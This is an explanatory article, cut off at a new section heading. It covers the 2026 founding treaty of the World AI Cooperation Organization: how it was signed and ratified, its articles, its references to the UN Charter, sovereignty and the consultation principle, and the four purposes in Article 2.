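# The founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization: its purposes, principles and rules for members

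## What was signed in Shanghai

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a new intergovernmental organization with headquarters in Shanghai. China proposed it in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 states signed its founding treaty, the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (the Agreement). By 9 November 2026, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first state to ratify the Agreement, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, a report by 曹 and 孙 (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua. China's foreign ministry was then still promising to bring the organization into operation.

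### What a founding treaty does

An intergovernmental organization is a body that states create by treaty and whose members are states. The United Nations is the best known, and the Universal Postal Union, which has coordinated international mail since 1874, is among the oldest. Forums like the G20, whose leaders meet and issue statements, have no such treaty, and neither do non-governmental organizations, which private people found under the law of a single country. Most intergovernmental organizations also have their own legal personality, so they can hire staff, own buildings, sign contracts and take a seat at meetings under their own name. In an August 2026 commentary on the Agreement, Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean, argues that if WAICO came to produce binding rules on AI, the UN could hardly keep the organization itself,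 as distinct from its member states, out of the UN's own AI talks.

The founding treaty is the organization's constitution. It sets out the organization's purpose and organs, how those organs make decisions, who pays, and how states join or leave. It also limits the organization's powers, since an international organization has only the powers its members gave it, expressly or by implication. Most of the Agreement's known articles concern the organization and how it works, whereas some other treaties regulate conduct directly. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, for example, obliges the states that join it to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

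States join a treaty in stages. By signing, a government endorses the text and usually signals that it intends to join. The treaty does not yet bind it, though under international law it should avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose in the meantime. Ratification is the formal act by which a signatory agrees to be bound, often after a vote in parliament. A state that never signed can agree to be bound in a single step, called accession. Even then, the treaty is not binding until it enters into force, usually once the number of states specified in its text have ratified it.

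The dates in Verdragenbank's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page of the Dutch government's treaty database, show how far apart these stages can lie. The European Union signed that convention on 5 September 2024 and ratified it on 15 May 2026, twenty months later. Andorra, Iceland and Israel signed on the same day as the EU, and the database has no ratification for any of them. (Magliveras wrote in August 2026 that nobody had ratified the convention, which the EU's entry contradicts.)

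Thresholds for entry into force vary just as widely. The Agreement needs three ratifications, while the UN treaty on marine life in the high seas needed 60. Morocco and Sierra Leone took that treaty past its threshold in September 2025, allowing it to take effect in January 2026, according to AZERTAC's *UN ‘high seas’ treaty clears ratification threshold*.

"Founding member" is the official label for the states that signed early. China's accounts of the ceremony give a state that title from the moment it signs, but a state that has signed and not ratified is not yet bound, and the organization does not exist until the treaty is in force. Reports are also inconsistent about whether later states signed or acceded. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, describes eight further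 states "acceding" after the ceremony. Yet Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) describes representatives of five of those eight signing the Agreement on 31 July. The difference matters because a state that signed late must still ratify, while one that acceded would have no further step to take.

### From proposal to ceremony

The idea grew out of the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles that China put forward in October 2023. The text that China (2025) later submitted to a UN commission on science and technology opens with the premise that AI governance concerns the fate of all humanity and is a task for every country. It calls on states to give development and security equal weight and to build consensus through dialogue. SESEC identifies two of the initiative's ideas as the groundwork for WAICO: respect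 for national sovereignty in the use of AI, and AI as a global public good developed under the UN framework. China followed the initiative in 2024 with the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All. Capacity building means the training, technology and institutional help that let a country develop and use AI itself. The plan's stated aim was to narrow the AI divide, the gap between countries in access to AI technology, computing power and skills.

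Premier Li Qiang proposed an organization based on these principles on 26 July 2025, at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reports that Li spoke of machine hallucinations, deepfakes and the proliferation of AI, described global AI governance as fragmented, and asked for a framework of rules backed by broad consensus. More than 1,000 representatives from more than 40 countries and international organizations attended the opening.

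A day later, Xinhua's *Chinese government proposes creation of global AI cooperation organization* (2025) added the official reasoning, citing unnamed people involved in the matter. They presented the proposal as a way to practise multilateralism and as a response to calls from the Global South (broadly, developing countries) for help in closing the divide. Shanghai was the tentative choice for the headquarters. China Daily reported that China hoped to draw on the city's strength in AI and was ready to discuss arrangements with any country willing to join.

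President Xi Jinping presented the proposal at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Gyeongju, South Korea, on 1 November 2025. This was the first time China's top leader had put it to a multilateral leaders' meeting, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). On 17 June 2026, officials in Beijing presented a white paper on global governance, and CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's international channel, reported from their press conference that China was accelerating work on the organization. The signing came a month later, ten days before the first anniversary of Li's speech.

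That is quick for a treaty with 29 signatories. The speed fits Magliveras's description of WAICO as multilateral in nature but "devised and so far executed by one state".

Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, names five of the other signatories: the foreign ministers of Laos and Pakistan, Kazakhstan's minister of artificial intelligence and digital development, Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs, and a deputy chief of staff from the Russian president's office. Under the law of treaties, foreign ministers can sign by virtue of their office, but the other officials would normally need "full powers", a document in which the state authorizes a named person to sign.

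The 29 comprised 13 Asian states, 10 African, 4 Latin American and 2 European (Belarus and Serbia), according to SESEC's list, which puts Russia in Asia. None belonged to the European Union or the G7.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres's attendance gave the occasion standing but did not make WAICO part of the UN. The official summary of the Agreement describes WAICO as an independent organization, whereas a specialized agency such as the World Health Organization has a formal agreement that ties it to the UN. The next day Xi opened the 2026 World AI Conference, with representatives of more than 100 countries present. He announced that WAICO had come into being, although it did not yet exist in law because no state had ratified the Agreement.

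### How the Agreement is built

The Agreement is short, with at least seventeen articles. It follows the usual order for a treaty of this kind, beginning with aims, then covering organs, finances and membership, and ending with clauses on how the treaty takes effect and how a state leaves. The article numbers and contents in the table come from Magliveras's commentary.

| Article | Subject | Main content |
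|---|---|---|
| 2 | Purposes | Human-centric AI available to all; wider international cooperation; a narrower AI divide; a joint response to risks |
| 3 | Functions | Six lines of work, in civilian AI only |
| 5 | Organs | A Council and a Secretariat |
| 6 | Council | The decision-making body, with an elected Chairperson |
| 7 | Decisions | Quorum of two thirds of members; consensus first, a two-thirds vote if consensus fails |
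| 9 | Finance | Yearly contributions from members, outside contributions, revenue from projects |
| 10 | Membership | Open to all states; the Council approves applications |
| 15 | Entry into force | Three ratifications |
| 17 | Withdrawal | Written notice of at least one year |

Magliveras does not discuss Articles 1, 4, 8, 11 to 14 or 16. SESEC, which gives no article numbers, reports that WAICO upholds the purposes and principles of the UN Charter and respects national sovereignty and "civilizational diversity", that the Secretariat carries out the Council's decisions, and that the Council may admit non-member states and intergovernmental organizations as observers. Provisions like these and the clause on the Shanghai headquarters probably fill several of the gaps. Founding treaties also commonly have articles on the legal immunities of the organization and its staff, on amendments, on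 disputes between members, and on the depositary, the government or official who keeps the original and receives the ratifications. Neither account makes clear whether the Agreement has all of these, or in what terms. The amendment rule would matter most, because it determines whether a majority can change the Agreement over a member's objection.

### Versions and languages

An English text of the Agreement is public on the website of the Digital Watch Observatory, a Geneva-based service that tracks digital policy. SESEC lists that page among its sources, and Magliveras also quotes phrases from an English text. The two accounts agree closely where they overlap. Both refer to an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory" environment for AI development and to AI that is "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy". Neither phrase appears in the official summary, so SESEC and Magliveras must have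 used the fuller wording or something derived from it. That is good reason to trust them on what the clauses contain, though it doesn't show that the English they used is an official version.

The agreement's Chinese title is 《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》. It appears in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), which prints the one-sentence decision by which China's legislature ratified the agreement. The last word of the title, 协定, means "agreement". Fudan University's headline uses "Convention" instead, but this makes no legal difference because a treaty binds the states that join it whatever its title. An official text should appear in the gazette of China's legislature, which Chinese law requires to publish treaties the legislature has ratified. The UN should also publish the text, because the UN Charter requires member states to register their treaties with the UN, which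 then publishes them. Registration normally follows entry into force.

A treaty's authentic texts are the versions the parties have adopted as legally definitive, and any other version is a translation. If there are two authentic texts, they carry equal authority unless the treaty provides otherwise, and a lawyer who finds a discrepancy has to look for the meaning that best reconciles them. Treaties usually name their authentic languages in the last article, but neither the official summaries of the Agreement nor the commentaries by Magliveras and SESEC identify them. Chinese is almost certainly one, given China's role as drafter and host, and English is a reasonable guess for another.

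The Chinese and English wordings do not match exactly. The summary in *成立世界人工智能合作组织协定签署仪式在上海举行* (冯 and 唐, 2026) uses 以人为本, literally "taking people as the root". China's foreign ministry translates this as "people-centered", while the phrase in the English text, by Magliveras's account, is "human-centric". The summary also uses 安全 to describe the direction in which AI should develop. This word covers both safety (the system does no accidental harm) and security (nobody can attack or abuse it). The official English has only "safe", while the purpose in Article 2 has "safe, secure". Any argument that depends on a single adjective in the Agreement will require comparing the authentic texts.

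### The summary and the full text

Most people who read about the Agreement in July 2026 read only a one-paragraph summary of it. China's foreign ministry issued a summary on the night of the ceremony, and Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gave a similar one in English. According to these summaries, WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organization in Shanghai that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, holds to "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits" (a formula of Chinese diplomacy) and puts people at the center. They say it promotes cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a beneficial, safe and fair way. Other outlets relied on wire services. CADE's *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization* drew on Xinhua, and The Next Web's *29 countries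 sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* drew on Reuters.

That official paragraph is consistent with the fuller accounts of the text, but it summarizes the Agreement's aims and omits several of its more consequential provisions. The largest omission is the limit to civilian AI in Article 3, which puts military uses outside WAICO's work. Indonesia's government did describe WAICO as a body for "civilian" artificial intelligence in an official statement, which MLex's *Indonesia joins global AI cooperation organization as founding member* (2026) relayed the day after the ceremony. The paragraph also omits WAICO's mandate, in the same article, to align members' governance rules and technical standards.

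Other details circulated almost at once. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a 17 July notice from a body of post-Soviet states' communications authorities, listed wider access to AI technologies and services among the objectives, in words close to those of Article 2. It also referred to the principles of the UN Charter, whereas the official summary mentions only the Charter's purposes.

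Some early reports said that the rules on voting, money and withdrawal had not been released. They are now available in Articles 7, 9 and 17, which include details missing from the summary. The Council can outvote a member when consensus fails, companies and private individuals may contribute to the budget if the Council approves, and a state that leaves must still meet obligations it had already incurred. The Council's rules of procedure and financial regulations are still to be written. Magliveras expects the rules of procedure to settle the Chairperson's powers and the financial regulations to set how much each member pays.

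## The guiding principles: the UN Charter and shared consultation

The fullest public list of WAICO's principles is in the Chair's Statement from the conference that opened in Shanghai the day after the signing, which BRICS Africa Channel published in *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference & High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2026). According to the statement, WAICO upholds the purposes and principles of the UN Charter and respects "the sovereignty of countries and the diversity of civilizations". It also adheres to equality, practises multilateralism, and commits itself to "extensive consultation and joint contribution for shared benefit" and to win-win cooperation.

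The Chair's Statement is the host's document, so it cannot establish the Agreement's wording. But SESEC, which lists the English text among its sources, gives the Charter, national sovereignty and civilizational diversity in the same order and almost the same words. Unless SESEC borrowed from the statement, both most likely follow the Agreement.

The list's location in the Agreement is less certain. It is not in any of the articles that Magliveras describes. The official summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has a shorter version directly after the definition of WAICO as an independent organization and before WAICO's aims. If the summary follows the order of the text, the principles are in the preamble or Article 1. Article 4, which falls between the functions and the organs, would also be a natural place for them. The location matters because an article can create obligations, while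 a preamble only explains the treaty.

The accounts also differ in their wording:

| Account | UN Charter | Sovereignty and civilizations | Consultation principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 16 July | "purposes" | absent | a "vision" that WAICO upholds |
| Xinhua, 16 July | "purposes" | absent | something WAICO is "committed to" |
| Chair's Statement, 17 July | "purposes and principles" | both present | one of several "fundamental principles" |
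| RCC, 17 July | "principles" | absent | absent |
| SESEC | "purposes and principles" | both present | absent |

"Purposes and principles" is the most likely reading. The two fuller accounts use it, and it is the stock phrase in UN documents and Chinese diplomacy, so a press officer shortening the text could easily have dropped half of it. RCC's version also oddly attaches the Charter's principles to the objective of expanding international cooperation, which suggests that Article 2 may contain its own reference to the Charter.

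### What the Charter reference brings in

The missing word would matter because the Charter sets out its purposes and principles in separate articles. Article 1 lists the UN's purposes: to keep international peace and security; to develop friendly relations based on the equal rights and self-determination of peoples; to cooperate in solving economic, social, cultural and humanitarian problems and in promoting respect for human rights; and to be a centre where nations harmonize their actions.

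The first principle in Article 2 of the UN Charter is the sovereign equality of all members, which gives Dominica, with roughly 70,000 people, the same legal standing as China. Members must also carry out their Charter obligations in good faith, settle disputes peacefully and refrain from threatening or using force. The article's last paragraph bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, except when the Security Council takes enforcement action.

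That last paragraph limits the UN itself. The duty of states not to coerce one another in their internal affairs comes from customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as binding. The General Assembly set out this duty in a 1970 declaration on friendly relations, and the International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that the United States had breached it by supporting armed rebels in Nicaragua. By analogy, an organization that pledges to uphold the Charter's principles should also stay out of its members' domestic affairs.

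How much protection this gives depends on what counts as domestic, which can change over time. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, held in 1923 that a matter is no longer purely domestic once a state has accepted international obligations about it. A WAICO member's rules for testing AI models are largely a domestic matter today. If the member later accepted a binding WAICO rule on testing, it could no longer answer a complaint by calling testing an internal affair.

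Article 1 of the Charter includes human rights among the purposes. Read literally, the official summary's "purposes" would therefore bring in human rights and leave out sovereign equality and non-intervention, the reverse of what most observers would expect from a treaty drafted in Beijing. This is probably an accident of shortening. Neither Magliveras nor SESEC reports a human rights clause in the Agreement, and if it has none, human rights enter the text mainly through the Charter reference. That reference is limited, because the Charter commits states to promoting respect for human rights but does not list the rights. Later treaties do, including one of the most important, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which China signed in 1998 and has not ratified.

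### When the Agreement and the Charter conflict

Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a member's Charter obligations prevail over its obligations under any other treaty if the two conflict. The other treaty remains valid, but the state must follow the Charter where it cannot comply with both.

Charter obligations include binding decisions of the Security Council, because Article 25 commits members to carry them out. In 1992, Libya relied on an aviation-safety treaty to resist handing over two suspects in the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. The International Court of Justice declined to protect Libya because a Council resolution demanding the suspects' surrender appeared to take priority over the treaty.

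Article 103 would apply to WAICO's members whether or not the Agreement mentioned the Charter. It could matter for Iran, which SESEC lists among the states that joined after the ceremony. On 28 August 2025 Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions that restrict supplies of nuclear and missile technology to Iran, and these took effect again in late September. If a WAICO project offered Iran computing equipment that fell under those restrictions, UN members would have to withhold it, whatever the project's terms. China and Russia, however, deny that the sanctions validly returned. Article 103 gives Charter obligations priority over conflicting treaty obligations, but it doesn't resolve a dispute about whether a Charter obligation exists.

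### An organization outside the UN

Many treaties invoke the UN Charter without creating a UN body. NATO's founding treaty opens with the parties reaffirming their faith in the Charter's purposes and principles. The charter of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a Eurasian grouping that includes China, Russia and India, has a similar passage.

The General Assembly can create a UN body by resolution, as it did with the children's fund UNICEF in 1946. An organization with its own treaty can also join the UN system as a specialized agency under Articles 57 and 63 of the Charter, by negotiating an agreement with the UN's Economic and Social Council that the General Assembly then approves. Neither has happened with WAICO, and Caixin Global (2026) describes it as operating outside the UN system. The General Assembly therefore has no authority over WAICO's budget, and decisions by WAICO's Council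 carry no UN authority. The Chair's Statement promises only that WAICO will "maintain communication" with other international organizations and explore forms of cooperation.

Secretary-General Guterres nevertheless welcomed WAICO. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he calls it a "natural development" of China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative and argues that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI. His description, though friendly, traces WAICO to a Chinese initiative and not to any UN decision.

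Magliveras is much less comfortable with the relationship. In his view, regulating AI globally was the UN's job under Articles 1 and 13 of the Charter. Article 13 charges the General Assembly with encouraging cooperation and the development of international law. He describes the UN as "in tatters" and expects newcomers to try to usurp its role. China's stated position is the opposite, as the Chair's Statement supports the UN's central role and its new bodies on AI. The Charter reference is consistent with either account. It limits what WAICO may properly do but does not require it to wait for the UN or follow the UN's lead.

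### National sovereignty

In law, sovereignty is a state's authority to make and enforce rules on its own territory without another state's permission. For AI, that means deciding which systems may operate there, what they may produce and where their data may be stored. In its 2023 initiative, China called on suppliers to respect other countries' sovereignty and obey their laws when selling them AI products. A company offering a chatbot in Vietnam, for example, would have to follow Vietnam's rules on political speech. Critics object that this idea shields censorship, and on its own it does. Human rights obligations have to provide the limit, which is one reason to quote the reference to the UN Charter in full.

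Developing countries often have something more material in mind. The South Centre is a Geneva-based think tank whose members are developing countries. Its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026), addressed to a UN forum, argued that these countries should control how others mine their national data and should share fairly in the gains. It recommended open-source AI (systems that others may freely use and modify) for "preserving national sovereignty and avoiding lock-in to any single tech ecosystem". Lock-in means that a customer could leave a supplier in theory but would have to pay too much to do it.

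A Chinese supplier can threaten this kind of sovereignty as easily as an American one can. A health ministry that runs its records on one country's models, cloud services and chips keeps all its legal authority but may still be unable to switch suppliers. SESEC raises the same worry about WAICO as a whole, and leaves open whether WAICO's structure will lead to "genuine pluralism or de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards". The South Centre's answer is that systems should be able to work together without having to be uniform.

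The Agreement contains both sides of this tension between sovereignty and alignment, since one of WAICO's functions under Article 3 is to align members' strategies, rules and standards. A text reproduced in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* combines the two in a single sentence, in which members strengthen coordination of "development strategies, governance rules, and technical standards" on the basis of respect for national sovereignty. Xi Jinping listed nearly the same three items in his keynote speech on 17 July 2026, but without the condition about sovereignty. That condition makes it hard to read the Shanghai Cooperation Organization's sentence as allowing the organization to impose coordination. If the Agreement puts sovereignty and alignment in separate clauses, a member could still argue that alignment can't be imposed, but it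 would have to connect the clauses itself.

China's partners are not the only ones to use the phrase. The declaration from the AI summit in New Delhi, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, commits its supporters to building a shared understanding of how AI can serve humanity "while respecting national sovereignty". India is not on SESEC's list of WAICO members.

### The diversity of civilizations

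This wording has a history in the Global Civilization Initiative, which Xi launched in March 2023. It calls on countries to respect the diversity of civilizations and not to impose their own values or models on others. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-proposed resolution making 10 June the International Day for Dialogue among Civilizations. Xi applied the idea to AI in the July 2026 keynote. He argued that AI should not erode the diversity of civilizations or the uniqueness of national cultures, and that "humanity's common values" should shape the values of AI.

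The easiest way to put this into practice is through language. A model that learned mostly from English or Chinese text will usually serve a speaker of Lao or Amharic less well, and its answers about family or religion may reflect foreign assumptions. Laos and Ethiopia are founding members, so a WAICO project to collect text and speech in their languages would fit the principle, and few governments would object to it. The South Centre supports open-source AI partly because local developers can adapt it to their own languages and cultures.

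The political use of the phrase is more contentious. The Chair's Statement calls for respect for differences in "social systems" as well as in histories and cultures, and a social system includes the way a country is governed. A government could therefore invoke diversity when outsiders criticize how it uses AI for surveillance. The Statement's passage on civilizations has no safeguard against that argument, but other international texts do. The declaration of the 1993 World Conference on Human Rights in Vienna accepts that cultural backgrounds matter but requires every state to meet its human rights duties regardless of its political system. UNESCO's 2001 declaration on cultural diversity rules out using diversity to justify infringing human rights.

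### The meaning of the consultation principle

The Chinese formula, 共商共建共享, repeats 共 ("together") before each of three verbs, which mean to discuss, to build and to enjoy. Xi explained the three parts in June 2014, in a speech to Arab ministers in Beijing about what became the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure and trade projects abroad. Discussing together meant pooling ideas so that projects took account of both sides' interests. Building together meant that each side contributed what it did best. Enjoying together meant that the results reached both peoples more fully and fairly.

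English translations lose some of the Chinese meaning. "Joint contribution" suggests money, whereas 共建 suggests construction, which a country could join by hosting a data centre or supplying recordings of its languages. The translations also differ from each other. In the foreign ministry's version, "shared benefits" is the last of three equal items. Xinhua's version is "extensive consultation and joint contribution for shared benefit", which makes benefit the goal of the other two. A member that had consulted and contributed but gained nothing would have a slightly stronger complaint under the ministry's wording, where sharing benefits is a standard in its own right.

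China first used the formula to guide projects and later developed it into a theory of world politics. Three Chinese government departments made it a principle of the Belt and Road in their 2015 action plan. In September 2017 the UN General Assembly included it in a resolution on the UN's role in global economic governance. The next month, the Chinese Communist Party wrote it into its constitution at its party congress, and Xi applied it to global governance in general in his report to the congress.

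By 2026 China was using the consultation formula to describe the international order it wants. On 17 June officials presented a white paper, whose title Fudan University gives as *More Just and Equitable Global Governance: China's Principles, Proposals and Actions*. CGTN's account of the press conference describes WAICO as a step towards a style of global governance built on the formula. The consultation principle in the Agreement is therefore closely associated with Chinese policy, and states that dislike that policy tend to dislike the principle's wording.

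### Objections at the UN, and China's answers

The best-known disputes have been more about phrases that often accompany the formula than about the formula itself. One such phrase is "win-win cooperation", which the Chair's Statement also lists among WAICO's principles. In March 2018 China proposed a resolution at the UN Human Rights Council on "mutually beneficial cooperation", a similar phrase. The resolution passed with 28 votes in favour, 17 abstentions and one vote against, from the United States. The US delegation argued that the pleasant-sounding language would benefit autocratic states at the expense of people whose rights those states must respect. It also objected to China's putting its leader's thinking into the vocabulary of human rights.

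A year later, a dispute over the Belt and Road itself held up a Security Council resolution renewing the mandate of the UN mission in Afghanistan. China wanted to keep a reference to the initiative that earlier resolutions had contained, but the United States refused. The US envoy complained that China was putting its own political priorities into a text about Afghanistan, and criticized the initiative's record on debt, corruption and transparency. China's envoy called the remarks prejudiced and said that the initiative helped Afghanistan's reconstruction and that more than 120 countries had signed cooperation documents under it. The Council settled for a short extension, and when it renewed the mandate again in September 2019, it left out the reference.

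India stayed away from the first Belt and Road summit in 2017 because one of the main routes, the China–Pakistan corridor, runs through a part of Kashmir that India claims. In India's view, a programme that promised consultation had gone ahead on disputed land over India's objections.

China usually replies that these phrases restate ordinary multilateralism and that most of the world has accepted them. People's Daily (2026), the Communist Party's newspaper, made this case in July 2026 by reporting that more than three quarters of the world's countries had joined the Belt and Road, with over 4,000 cooperation projects and more than $1 trillion invested. It said the initiative had moved from a Chinese proposal to international practice.

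Those figures are good evidence that governments want the projects, but weaker evidence that they make decisions jointly, because the Belt and Road has no founding treaty and no council in which participants vote. Each government mostly deals with China directly, and a small borrower consulting alone with a large lender can't easily refuse. WAICO has a council where members can compare offers and form coalitions, so SESEC's comparison with the Belt and Road fits it less well. The US objection about origins is harder to answer, because including even a harmless phrase in a treaty can signal whose programme the signatories have joined.

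### Which clauses put the formula into effect

The Agreement supports consultation most firmly. Every member sits in the Council, and Article 7 requires members to exhaust every effort to reach consensus before they vote. This requirement will be legally binding once the Agreement is in force.

However, this consultation is among governments, while Magliveras points out that AI development mostly takes place in private companies. Article 9 lets companies give money if the Council approves, but no article he describes gives companies, researchers or users a right to be heard. The Council could set up subsidiary bodies for them, though nothing in his account suggests that it must.

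On contribution, Article 9 requires members to make a yearly payment to the budget. No known clause obliges them to provide computing power, models, data or training, so the binding commitment to build together is limited. The most concrete offers so far are China's own. In the keynote, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over five years, cooperation centres with six regional and international groupings, and access for 30 countries to MAZU, an AI-powered weather warning system. The training places average about 1,000 a year for the whole developing world. Xi made these promises in China's name, so WAICO's other members do not decide how China distributes the benefits and cannot claim them under the Agreement.

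Shared benefit is the principle with the least support in the Agreement's reported terms. Articles 2 and 3 make wider access to AI a purpose of WAICO and give it a platform for matching members' needs with suppliers, but no reported clause entitles members to a share of any benefit. By contrast, the UN treaty on marine life in the high seas requires parties to share the benefits of genetic material collected there, and requires developed countries to pay into a special fund at half the rate of their assessed contributions. The South Centre says in its recommendations that knowledge sharing and technology transfer in AI "should be mandated", but on the available accounts, the Agreement only encourages them.

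### What binds and what guides interpretation

The Agreement will not make these principles binding until it enters into force. But the UN Charter already binds WAICO's founding members because they belong to the UN. The customary rule against intervention also binds them already, and both obligations would continue if WAICO collapsed.

Once the agreement is in force, the legal effect of its principles will depend largely on where they appear in the text. Under Article 31 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty's words have their ordinary meaning, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes the preamble, so a principle stated there can help a lawyer choose between two plausible readings of an article, but it does not normally create a duty by itself.

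An operative article can create duties, though a very general one may add little. The International Court of Justice considered such an article in 1996, in a case Iran brought after US forces destroyed several of its oil platforms. In the first article of a 1955 treaty, the two countries had promised "firm and enduring peace and sincere friendship", and Iran argued that the attacks violated this article. The court held that the article set an objective for interpreting the rest of the treaty and could not by itself give the court jurisdiction over the attacks. Iran had to rely on a more specific article, about freedom of commerce. A member that accused another of failing to share benefits would probably face the same difficulty, if it could find a court or tribunal with power to hear the case.

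The principles may have more effect on WAICO itself. In the Chair's Statement, they guide the organization, so a member could argue that a Council decision went against them and exceeded WAICO's powers. That argument would be hard to win, because in a 1962 opinion on UN peacekeeping costs, the International Court of Justice presumed that an organization acts within its powers when its action is appropriate to one of its stated purposes.

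Suppose two thirds of the Council voted for a common safety test for AI systems that members' governments buy, and an outvoted member claimed that the test violated its sovereignty. The claim would fail if the Agreement clearly gave the Council power to bind members. Consenting to a treaty is an exercise of sovereignty, as the Permanent Court of International Justice held in 1923 in a dispute over passage through the Kiel Canal. But Article 3, as Magliveras summarizes it, refers only to aligning and coordinating rules and standards. Because that wording is loose, respect for sovereignty is a good reason to treat the test as a recommendation. If the Council had also called the vote before hearing the member's objections, the member could cite the consultation principle to support a stricter reading of "every effort" in Article 7, and ask the Council to reopen the decision.

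## The four purposes in Article 2: human-centric, open, accessible and safe AI

Article 2 contains WAICO's purposes. In Magliveras's close paraphrase, there are four:

- to develop and apply AI with a human-centric approach, so that it is available to all;
- to widen cooperation between countries on AI and create together an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory" environment in which it can develop;
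- to bridge the AI divide by making AI technologies and services more accessible;
- to address AI's risks, challenges and impacts collectively, while promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy" AI.

Neither Magliveras nor SESEC reports a definition of any of these terms. There was little room for definitions, since the whole treaty is nine pages long according to Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a scholar of internet policy, who describes it in DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (2026). (DENIC runs Germany's .de domain.)

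Article 2 states the organization's purposes, so a member does not breach it if its companies sell an unsafe chatbot. The article matters mainly because it defines what WAICO may work on. In 1996 the International Court of Justice refused to answer a question from the World Health Organization about whether international law allowed the use of nuclear weapons. The court reasoned that the WHO could deal with the weapons' effects on health, but that the legality of using them lay outside its field. WAICO's purposes are so broad that few questions about civilian AI would fall outside its field.

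### "Beneficial, safe and fair"

The official summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives a single aim, that AI should develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction" for all humanity, and does not list the four purposes. Xinhua attributes the quoted phrase to the Agreement, so it may come from the preamble or Article 1.

The Chinese original, 有益、安全、公平, comes from domestic policy. Xi Jinping used the phrase in April 2025 at a study session of the Communist Party's Politburo, when speaking about China's AI industry. According to Fudan University, he used it again at the Asia-Pacific summit that November, when speaking about AI worldwide.

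The summary uses "fair" to describe AI itself, while Article 2, as Magliveras reports it, uses "fair" and "just" to describe the environment in which countries develop AI. Suppose a bank's scoring software turns down applicants from one ethnic group more often than equally creditworthy applicants from another. The software is plainly unfair in the summary's sense, but someone who wanted WAICO to take up the problem under Article 2 would have to call it unethical or untrustworthy, because the article's fairness wording concerns relations between countries.

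### Human-centric AI, available to all

Western governments had given "human-centric" a fairly clear meaning before WAICO used the term. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its non-binding AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Under these principles, anyone who develops or operates an AI system should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including privacy, non-discrimination and labour rights. The Government of Canada's *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) also commits participants to AI that is "human-centric and grounded in human rights". The explicit mention of human rights suggests that its drafters did not think "human-centric" was enough by itself.

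Several of WAICO's founding members have accepted this meaning elsewhere. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to the Global Partnership on AI, which grew out of the Canadian and French plan for a panel. China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa are in the G20, which welcomed a set of AI principles in June 2019. The G20 drew these principles from the OECD's and kept the references to human rights and democratic values.

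The UN General Assembly then used the term in March 2024, in its first resolution devoted to AI. The United States led the drafting, and 55 states, including Brazil, Kenya, Serbia, South Africa, Uzbekistan and Zambia, sponsored the draft of 11 March. The draft begins by reaffirming the UN Charter and recalling the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The adopted resolution treats "human-centric" as one quality of a trustworthy system, alongside respect for human rights and the protection of privacy. It also calls on states to stop using AI systems that they cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. In July 2024 the Assembly adopted a second resolution, proposed by China, on building AI capacity in developing countries, which refers to the March resolution but is mostly about training, technology and money. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening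 ceremony*, cites only the July resolution.

The Chinese term for "human-centric", 以人为本, became a Communist Party slogan in 2003 under Hu Jintao, when the leadership wanted officials to look beyond economic growth to people's welfare. The Chinese text of the Global AI Governance Initiative applies the term to AI. It sets the goal of the common well-being of humanity, on condition that AI developers safeguard the security of society and respect 人类权益, "the rights and interests of humanity". The passage does not use 人权, the usual Chinese word for human rights. 权益 is a broader term, common in consumer and labour law, and here it applies to humanity as a whole.

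The two meanings can lead to different judgments of the same system. If a city connects its street cameras to face-recognition software and crime falls, the system has arguably served the people in the Chinese sense. Under the OECD Principles, the city would also have to protect residents' privacy and give anyone the software wrongly matched a way to contest the match. Article 2 does not specify which meaning WAICO should use, so a member could argue for either.

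"Available to all" is easier to test but also ambiguous, because "all" could mean all people or all states. A free health chatbot that works in Amharic as well as English would serve this purpose on either reading. A government that used AI tools in its ministries but blocked the public from using them would violate that purpose only if "all" means all people.

### Human rights, privacy, democracy and human control

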